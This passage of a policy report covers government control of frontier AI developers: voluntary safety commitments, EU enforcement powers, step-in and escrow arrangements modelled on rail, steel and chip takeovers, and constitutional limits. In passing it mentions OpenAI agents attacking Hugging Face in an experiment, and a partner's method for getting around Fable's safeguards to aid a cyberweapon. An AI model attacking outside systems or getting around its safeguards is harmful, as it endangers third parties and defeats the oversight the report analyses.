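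- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
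- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to.

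The Accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carried the Reuters report of the meeting, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

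| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

There is no deadline for an auditor to finish anything.

None of the four layers sends a report to the government. If the company on the campus had signed, its internal controls would have caught the failed test, and its auditor might have confirmed that the controls worked. The board committee would have been responsible for making sure the company fixed the problem, but it would also have decided what counted as fixed. The committee wouldn't be required to have the power to stop a release, which the attorneys general secured for OpenAI's safety committee.

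The auditors are a weak point too, because each company chooses and pays its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks of the deal, "Who audits the AI auditors?" She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but accounting has faced the same problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress required the auditors of listed companies to register with an overseer that inspects their work, but AI auditors have no such overseer.

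A company that announced an auditor but never hired one might face a claim for deceiving its customers or investors. The penalty would be for the false statement and would not restrict the model's release.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on promises. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. They must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Three articles let the Commission check and enforce this:

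- *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information, which can include the company's own test results.
- *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or even to the source code. It can do this when the company's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- *Article 93* lets it require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

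The Article 93 measures are formally "requests" under the Act, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A model that earned €2 billion a year would make that much in less than four months, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company, though open defiance would endanger the rest of its European business.

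These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any company to restrict or withdraw a model. It may have requested information under Article 91, which it can do without a public announcement.

The powers are better suited to withdrawing a model than to delaying one. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission would therefore have trouble blocking a first release, and more trouble stopping a dangerous experiment inside a company, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It can get some warning through a code of practice, which most leading developers have signed but Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model's risks around the time of launch.

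| Decision | Executive Order 14409 | The Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | No | Doubtful before the model is on the market |
| Require or change safeguards | Advice only | No; the board committee oversees fixes | Yes |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | No | Yes, within the EU, but not published weights |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | The government's own hacking tests, if the company takes part | No; reports go to the board | Yes, backed by fines |
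| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | No | No | No |

### Proposals for a power to block

The binding American rules are state laws, and they mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives the state no power to block a model's release. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban out of the final law.

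Duball reported in September that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The most detailed recent proposal from a company is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

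Under any form of release review, the company on the campus could keep its failed model off the market and still use it to build a successor. A power over training would fill that gap. Training is also easier to interrupt than a release, because a large run takes weeks or months on a cluster that fills several buildings. An official who hears about a run late may still have time to stop it, especially if an evaluator is on site.

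Judging the risk is harder, though, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to predict its abilities from those of earlier models and from the company's plans, and the company would know far more about both. As the Davis-Besse case suggests, officials might plausibly ask for proof of danger that nobody could supply.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. Parts of the plan fit that charge. Resident evaluators and risk assessments cost roughly the same whether a company has $20 billion in revenue or none, so they burden newcomers most. A law could exempt companies below a certain level of computing power, but a newcomer would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival.

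The charge applies less well to the waiting period, which would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model and give the others two or three months to catch up. The government would also need to exercise less judgement than if it had the power to block training, much as a reactor's technical specifications save an official from having to decide whether to shut it down. It would only have to decide whether the new model was "much stronger" than the last, though the company would have good reason to argue that it wasn't.

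## Step-in rights and operators of last resort

A *step-in right* lets a government, or someone it appoints, run a project for a limited time without buying it. The private owner keeps its shares and normally gets the project back. If officials used this right on the campus, they would no longer have to persuade the company to hold back the model that failed its biological-risk test, because they would be running the data centres themselves, though not necessarily the model.

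Several other arrangements also put someone new in charge:

| Arrangement | What happens | Who owns the business |
|---|---|---|
| Step-in | The government or its appointee runs the project for a time | The same owner |
| Termination | The government ends the contract and needs a new operator | The same owner, without the project |
| Insolvency administration | An administrator runs a failed company, mainly for its creditors | The same owner, until a sale |
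| Requisition | The government takes property, or the use of it, and pays compensation | The government may take only possession |
| Nationalization | The company passes to the state | The state |

Some countries adapt insolvency law for essential services. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, its administrators had to keep supplying its customers, with government money, until a rival bought the business.

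### A standard clause

Britain's Treasury wrote a standard step-in clause for its private finance contracts, under which companies built and maintained schools, hospitals and prisons. The government stopped signing new contracts of this kind in 2018, but hundreds are still running. The clause has five parts:

1. *Trigger.* The public authority may step in if it reasonably believes it must act because of a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment, or to carry out a legal duty. The contractor need not have broken the contract.
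2. *Notice.* The authority tells the contractor in writing what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to take.
3. *Scope.* The authority may do what it gave notice of, and whatever else that makes necessary. The contractor must give reasonable help.
4. *Payment.* If the contractor is not at fault, the authority keeps paying it in full. If the contractor's breach caused the problem, the authority deducts its own costs.
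5. *Stepping out.* The contractor takes the work back when the authority has finished. The government's template for large service and IT contracts also makes the supplier produce a plan for resuming work.

Suppose a hospital pays a contractor £1 million a month, then steps in for a month and spends £300,000 doing so. If the contractor did nothing wrong, it still gets its full £1 million, and the hospital spends £1.3 million in total. If the contractor is in breach, the hospital deducts the £300,000 from the contractor's payment and spends its usual £1 million.

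The banks that financed the project have a separate step-in right. Before the authority can terminate the contract, it must warn them and give them time to appoint someone to fix the problem or to find a replacement contractor. Banks insist on this because they may not be repaid if the contract is terminated. A bank that lent billions for the campus would want the same protection.

The trigger in the Treasury's clause would arguably cover a model that helps people make biological weapons. But the authority can step into only the services the contract covers, and under the campus lease those might be just water, power and site security.

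### Britain's railways

An *operator of last resort* is a public body that must keep a service running when its private operator fails or the government removes it. The Railways Act 1993, which opened British train services to private companies, left the government with a duty to keep trains running if a contract ended early. DfT Operator's *DFTO and its subsidiary entities tax strategy* (2026) explains that the Department for Transport set the company up to meet that duty. Earlier public companies did the same job. Before the government decided to take over the whole industry, they had stepped in six times in England:

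| Service | Takeover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| South Eastern | November 2003 | The rail authority lost confidence in the operator's financial management |
| East Coast | November 2009 | The operator's parent would not cover its losses |
| East Coast | June 2018 | The operator had promised more revenue than it could earn |
| Northern | March 2020 | Poor service and failing finances |
| Southeastern | October 2021 | The operator had not declared more than £25 million it owed the government |
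| TransPennine Express | May 2023 | Months of cancellations; the government let the contract expire |

The 2021 and 2023 takeovers each came less than three weeks after the government announced them. The government could move that fast because a British train company owns very little. Network Rail, a public body, owns most of the track, and leasing companies own most of the trains. Under employment law, the staff transfer to the new operator on their existing terms. Each contract also requires the operator to keep a handover package with the information a successor would need.

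Results have varied. The public East Coast company paid the government about £1 billion before a private operator took over in 2015, and that operator's contract failed three years later. TransPennine Express cancelled far fewer trains after its takeover, although a new overtime agreement and a temporarily reduced timetable helped. Northern was still cancelling many Sunday trains in 2024. According to Putney.news' *Your trains have got worse three years running* (2026), about 11 trains a day are cancelled at Putney in London, up from seven three years earlier, even though the line's operator became public in May 2025. One station is weak evidence, and some of that rise may have come before the takeover. But a change of owner can be expected to do little by itself when the staff, trains and track stay the same.

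Public operation has since become the norm. Under a 2024 law, the government takes over the remaining services as their contracts end. The Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026) counts 10 of the department's 14 operators as public and gives 13 December 2026 as the date of the next transfer, Great Western Railway.

### British Steel

The British government had no standby operator for steel. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe has the country's last two working blast furnaces. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day. Jingye rejected an offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces and began consulting staff on closure. Restarting a blast furnace that has cooled too far is costly and complicated, so the government had to act before the furnaces ran out of raw materials.

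On 28 March, officials advised ministers not to intervene, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). They had no budget or legal power to do so. Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials were falling through and that the works had only days of stock above its minimum.

The UK Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* as an emergency law that day. The Act first lets a minister direct a steel company and its managers to keep specified equipment in use, which can include hiring people, appointing officers and making payments. If they disobey, or the minister thinks they might, the minister can do anything with the equipment that the company could do. Officials may enter by force, and anyone who deals with the company must give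 reasonable help. People who disobey can face up to two years in prison. The government can recover its costs from the company or its parent group, and can choose whether to pay compensation.

Officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY reached Scunthorpe that evening. Jingye still owned every share, but its representatives lost access to the site and the company's accounts. British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. On 25 April the works was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and a ship brought more on 30 April.

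The workforce helped, growing from 3,683 permanent employees to 4,052 by the end of January 2026, and some people who had left came back. Steel output still fell short of the weekly plan almost every week, partly because the equipment was old.

The department provided £359 million in the first 295 days, or about £1.2 million a day. That is well above the loss Jingye reported, although the two figures measure different things and the government presumably had to rebuild stocks. The total had reached £555 million by 18 June 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026).

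The National Audit Office found that the government had intervened without a clear exit strategy. The government had promised to repeal the emergency law as soon as possible, but in July 2026 it nationalized British Steel under a new law. The minister Blair McDougall told Parliament that an independent valuer would judge what Jingye was owed, and that the amount "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel* (2026)). In September the Public Accounts Committee put the continuing cost at £1.3 million a day and said the government still had no credible plan to make the company sustainable.

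The intervention kept the furnaces lit, as ministers wanted in April 2025. But a temporary takeover is hard to end if the business loses money and the old owner wanted to close it.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government already had a law it could use when it intervened at Nexperia, a maker of simple chips that carmakers buy in large numbers. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, whose controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. In June 2025, American officials had warned that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

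On 30 September the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to Zhang's alleged transfer of money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

The order was closer to a veto than a takeover. It barred Nexperia and 30 related entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. The ministry could also block or reverse the company's decisions, but it did not send anyone to run the factories.

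An Amsterdam court went further in a separate case that some of Nexperia's board members brought. In early October it suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a decisive vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

These appointees had legal control of the whole group but practical control only outside China. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan that assembles and tests chips (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026)). In October the Chinese government blocked exports from the plant, and carmakers rushed to secure supplies. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses its Chinese units of ignoring head office, refusing to pay for wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips), opening unauthorised bank accounts and taking the corporate seals, the stamps that Chinese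 companies use to sign documents.

China lifted the export ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order as a goodwill gesture, but the court's measures stayed in force and the company stayed split. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia and found that the split had severely disrupted production, as Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reported. By September the Chinese side was making chips from Chinese wafers and expected to have its own complete supply chain by the end of the year. The Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

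Both sides have also gone to friendly courts. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $300 million). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claims that the fines could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now asking investors about a majority or minority stake, but deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech.

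The Dutch order and the court's measures came so close together that it is hard to say which did more to provoke the split. They may have kept some technology in Europe that would otherwise have left. But their immediate result was a shortage of the chips that the government wanted to make sure Europe could get in an emergency.

### Gazprom Germania

Germany had more success with Gazprom Germania, though at much greater cost. The company belonged to Gazprom, Russia's state gas exporter, and controlled gas storage and supply businesses that German utilities relied on. In late March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom tried to transfer the company to an obscure new owner, who ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the German economy ministry appointed the Federal Network Agency, the energy network regulator, as trustee, with the power to vote the shares and replace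 the managers.

In May, Russia banned gas deliveries to the company and most of its subsidiaries. The trustee's control of the company did not restore those deliveries, so the company had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. A state bank initially lent it between €9 billion and €10 billion for this. Germany nationalized the company that November under a new name, SEFE, and its customers kept receiving gas. Germany also took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

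### Truman's steel mills

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most American steel mills, although no statute authorized the seizure.

This may have been the easiest takeover in practice. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States, the union called off its strike, and the mills kept working. But the companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

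### What a takeover needs

| | Staff | Assets | Suppliers | Money | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rail | Moved with the service | Track and trains mostly belonged to others | Contracts carried over | Public budget | Public company on standby |
| British Steel | Stayed | Mostly at one site in England | Delivered once the government paid | Public loans with no set limit | Officials, EY and new managers, within days |
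| Nexperia | Chinese units broke away | Largest assembly plant in China | The two halves stopped supplying each other | The company's own | None under the government's order |
| Gazprom Germania | Largely stayed | Storage in Germany | Russia stopped deliveries | Loans from a state bank | The energy regulator |
| US steel, 1952 | Stayed until the ruling | In the United States | Kept delivering | The companies' own | The companies' own presidents |

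Germany could replace a supplier by spending money, but the Dutch government could not obtain a plant in Dongguan that way. It also helped that the workers at Scunthorpe shared the government's aim, since Jingye was planning to close the furnaces and the takeover protected their jobs.

### Running the campus

Suppose the campus lease includes a broad step-in clause, and the government uses it on the day the company announces the release of its failed model. The government could run the buildings, since specialist contractors already handle power, cooling and security at many data centres, and most would probably work for whoever paid them. It could also hire a replacement firm in advance.

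Running the model takes four more things:

- *The weights.* A careful company encrypts the file, so the disks are useless without the key.
- *Access keys.* These decrypt the weights and let administrators into the system. The company may keep them elsewhere and can cancel them remotely, which would leave officials in much the same position as Nexperia's head office without its Chinese seals.
- *Software.* The company's own programs spread the model across thousands of chips, handle customers' requests and run the safety filters.
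- *Engineers.* Someone has to fix these programs when they fail.

A law like the British Steel Act could make it a crime to withhold a key, but keeping the engineers would be much harder. Steelworkers in Scunthorpe had few similar jobs nearby, whereas an AI engineer can probably find another job within a week. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit when the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, and they might object even more strongly to a government takeover.

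The clause would also be limited to the campus, so the company could still release the model from a copy elsewhere. A takeover of the whole company would cover every copy it held in the country, but an office abroad could refuse to cooperate, as Nexperia's Chinese units did.

The best-prepared operator would probably be a cloud company that already serves the developer's models to customers. It has the weights, much of the software and trained staff. During the OpenAI crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, assured customers that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." A government could pay such a company to stand ready to take over. But the company may also be an investor in the developer or a competitor, so it would have its own reasons to want or oppose the takeover.

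### Three narrower rights

A government could ask for less than the right to run the whole campus. It could secure the right to keep a service running, the right to shut one down, or an *escrow* arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it only if agreed events occur.

| Decision | Run the campus | Keep a service running | Shut a service down | Weights in escrow |
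|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Only from the campus | No | Only if the clause covers launches | No |
| Require or change safeguards | Only on the campus, with the engineers' help | Yes, on the version the new operator runs | Only as a condition of restarting | Only on the government's copy |
| Withdraw a deployed model | Only from the campus | No | Yes, but not published weights | No |
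| Obtain test results and incident reports | Only records the clause covers | Only for the service it runs | No | The government can run its own tests after a handover |
| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Yes, if the clause allows that purpose | Only by keeping existing government access | No | Model access, if the government has chips |

A right to keep a service running is closest to the railway arrangement. It would help if the company went bankrupt while hospitals depended on its model. The new operator would run the existing model until customers had moved elsewhere, so it wouldn't need researchers to train another. If the service used 45,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, computing would cost $3.24 million a day, or about $292 million for 90 days, though customers' payments would cover some of it. The landlord, electricity supplier and software licensors would have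 to agree in advance to deal with the new operator. The operator would also need staff who could repair the safety filters, because users keep finding ways around them.

Shutting a service down requires much less than running it, because the government doesn't need the weights, the software or a replacement operator. Cutting power to the data center campus would work, but it would also stop everyone else's computing jobs there. A better option is a clause requiring the company to keep a tested way to switch off each model and a current list of every place that model runs.

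The British Steel Act's wording would be a poor model for this right because it allows directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of equipment. A minister could perhaps order a pause under such a law to fix a safety problem, but a permanent shutdown would contradict the law's purpose.

Escrow is common in the software industry. A customer that depends on a program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. For model weights, the agent could store an encrypted copy and split the key into three parts, any two of which would decrypt it. The company, a government agency and an independent custodian would each hold one part. The agency could not decrypt the weights alone, but it could do so with the custodian if the company collapsed.

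The company would have to deposit each new version of the model with the escrow agent, together with the software that runs it. The agent should also test the deposit periodically by starting the model from it, because an untested deposit may be incomplete. The extra copy gives thieves another target, so the agent would need security at least as good as the company's.

Bankruptcy is a good trigger for giving the government a copy of the weights because it is easy to verify and is when the government is most likely to need them. A failed safety test would be a worse trigger if the aim was to stop the campus model, because the government would receive a copy of a dangerous model and the company would still have its own.

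## Legal and institutional limits on the government's use of its rights

Officials can use a control right to make an AI company more careful or less careful, and in 2026 the US government pushed in both directions.

### Does more state control make AI safer?

Giving the government control over release decisions should make AI safer only if the government wants more caution than the company does, and sometimes it does not. The argument for state control usually starts from the company's incentives. A company earns the profit from a risky release but bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will take more risk than the public should accept. The argument then assumes that the government would be more cautious.

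If the two agree, it hardly matters who decides. The table shows what happens to the failed model on the campus if they disagree.

| Who wants the release | Company decides alone | Government can block | Government can command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company | Released | Held back | Held back |
| Only the government | Held back | Held back | Released |

A reckless government with a right to command can overrule a careful company, while one with only a right to block can at worst approve what the company already wanted. A government that can order a company to add a safeguard, such as a biology filter, can usually also order it to remove one.

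The Pentagon's demand for Claude without limits on its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is the clearest case of the government pressing an AI company to be less cautious. In September 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to secure American systems first. That may be a good reason, but the request would also delay an outside check on the models.

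The government also pushed for more caution. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

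The Pentagon wanted to use a model, while Commerce worried about how others would use one. This suggests that a right meant to make AI safer should belong to an office that isn't also a customer.

A right to block is harder to use against safety, but officials can still misuse it. They could refuse consent to a harmless update until the company drops an unrelated safeguard, in effect using the veto to give orders. They could also use it to favour a rival. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the June order. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government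 reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the order, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The order may have been justified, but outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were responding to the model or to a company they disliked.

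### Fear of the state and fear of the companies

People who fear state power over AI point out that a government already has an army, police and prosecutors. It has always needed many people to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers, analysts and censors would make such refusals a weaker check on the government. Dario Amodei made a related argument in a January 2026 essay that called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Customers who distrust an AI company can also switch to another one more easily than they can switch governments.

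People who fear the companies point out that nobody elected their executives. A company can quickly rewrite its safety policy under pressure from investors and rivals, and the people a dangerous model might harm never agreed to the risk. Voters can at least remove a government, and courts can require it to justify its actions. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that it is "certainly appropriate for the government to recall dangerous products", but he also called the approach taken in June "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

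People can fear both the companies and the state, but the two fears call for different rights. The fear of companies is mostly about releases that nobody can stop, which government rights to block and to know would address. The fear of the state is mostly that it will order the use of AI against people. A government with only the rights to block and to know would ease much of the first fear without adding much to the second, but it couldn't commandeer computing power in a real emergency.

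### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property or liberty without due process, which generally means notice and a chance to respond. The leading case on foreign investment is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. In September 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell them.

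The court held that the government should have told Ralls about the action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to show Ralls any classified evidence (Jones Day, 2014), and Ralls could not ask the judges to decide whether the wind farms threatened national security. The ruling came almost 22 months after Obama's order, and the two sides settled the following year.

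JD Supra notes that Ralls had a property interest to defend because it had bought the wind farms before the review began, but that most investors ask for approval before they buy. A foreign investor that hasn't yet bought its shares in an AI company may therefore have a weaker claim to a hearing.

Due process affects revoked licences, bans on suppliers, and golden shares and other terms that come out of these reviews. How much it slows the government depends on how readily judges accept that a matter is urgent. In Anthropic's California case, Judge Lin found no urgency that excused the government from hearing the company first. The Washington court accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also found that the lack of advance notice had done no lasting harm,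 because the Pentagon later sent Anthropic its evidence, considered the company's reply and rejected it.

### When the Constitution binds the company

The Constitution's guarantees of individual rights mostly restrain governments, not companies. So an AI company that belongs to the government generally can't ban a customer for political views, though a private one can, subject to other laws.

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to display his political advertisement at Penn Station in New York. The statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that this label couldn't settle the matter. Amtrak counted as part of the government for constitutional rights because the government had:

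- created it by special law
- done so to pursue government goals
- kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

No government stake in this area so far comes close to meeting the test. The government didn't create Intel and can't appoint its board. Even the 60.8% holding in General Motors was a temporary stake in an existing company. But a national AI laboratory that Congress set up with a government-appointed board would probably meet it.

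A laboratory that is part of the government might find some safeguards harder to run. A private company can scan users' conversations for signs that someone is building a weapon, but the same scan by a government laboratory may count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Refusing to help make a pathogen should be legally safe, but banning users for offensive opinions probably wouldn't be.

### Conditions and takings

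The doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions* bars the government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to deny. The doctrine applies to leases, grants, contracts and negotiated golden shares. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS abroad. The government may decide what its own programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

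The campus lease could therefore require a biological-risk test, but not a promise to stop criticising the president. A term about what the company's models may tell all its customers would be harder to classify. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* finds no constitutional problem with the golden share, because its terms don't appear to affect any constitutional right that the Supreme Court has extended to companies. A government veto over a model's political answers might affect such a right.

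The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. A licence that required an AI company to hand over a fifth of its chips for free would face the same objection.

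The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. But it also held that a company that submits secret data to get a licence, knowing how the government may use it, generally can't challenge that use later as a taking. A government that wants test results or a copy of a model's weights should therefore state how it may use them before the company submits anything.

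Takings law mainly affects step-in rights, requisitions and compulsory handovers. It usually requires the government to pay compensation but doesn't forbid these actions, as long as a statute authorises them. Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Takings law protects a company much less when the government delays a release, because a court would be unlikely to call a temporary safety restriction a taking.

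### Is training a model protected speech?

The First Amendment clearly protects what a company tells the public about AI. Judge Lin based her finding of retaliation partly on the government's statement that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. She inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared the company. The Washington court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but concluded that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term.

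The disagreement shows how hard it is to prove retaliation when a company has both criticised the government and rejected its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Neither ruling settles whether training a model is itself speech. Developers can argue that training resembles editing, because they choose which answers a model should give. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expressive. But models also carry out tasks, and courts let governments regulate what software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death,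 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

If training is speech, the government's right to order a company to retrain a model would be the most vulnerable in court, because the order would compel the company to express something. Licences and vetoes over releases would also face stricter review. Even then, a narrow rule about help with biological weapons would be much more likely to be upheld than one about political opinions.

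Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export controls exempt widely distributed software, partly to protect free access to information, and that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption.

### Designs that constrain the holder

Constitutional law leaves officials a lot of discretion, so the statute or contract that creates a right should limit how they can use it.

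| Design | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Consent by two bodies | After Trump leaves office, US Steel will need consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments | Both answer to the same president |
| Published reasons | Belgium's energy minister had to give reasons for opposing a sale of gas infrastructure | Reasons may reveal a flaw that attackers could use |
| Fixed triggers | A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down | A danger that nobody listed triggers nothing |
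| Expiry dates | A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | Renewal becomes routine, as with the emergency over Iran that began in 1979 |
| Court review | Judge Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation under one statute | Her final ruling took more than five months |
| Independent trustee | From 2009, three trustees held the government's stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG | Voters can't remove a bad trustee, and officials may appoint an ally |
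| Ring-fenced fund with no votes | The retirement plan for federal employees may not vote the shares it owns | The public gives up influence over the company |

Requiring two bodies to agree reduces misuse but also prevents some good decisions. Suppose each body would approve an abusive order 10% of the time and a justified one 80% of the time. If they judge independently, both would approve an abusive order only 1% of the time, but a justified one only 64% of the time. If both follow instructions from the same president, the second approval adds almost no protection. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were a better pair in OpenAI's reorganisation because neither works for the other.

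The June order shows how publishing the government's reasons can help outsiders check an order's legal basis. Commerce kept its letter to Anthropic secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Lawyers could then see that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* argues that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what would resolve it. Commerce could have explained this without publishing the method of attack.

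Court review came too late to affect that order. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted it a week later.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends placing public shareholdings in a fund that is separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, with its votes capped or suspended. Any board seats would go to independent people with a narrow financial role. These limits would stop officials from using the shares to direct model outputs, but not from applying pressure through contracts or export licences.

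A government could combine several of these designs and make it easier to tighten safeguards than to loosen them. For example, an agency could hold back the campus model on its own for 14 days, about as long as a federal judge can bind someone without hearing their side. To extend the hold, the agency would have to publish its reasons and persuade a court. An order to remove a safeguard would need published reasons and court approval before it took effect, because leaving a biology filter on for another month rarely hurts anyone. The Pentagon would object that a model's refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, so the rule might need an exception for systems that only the military uses.

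### A named president or an agency

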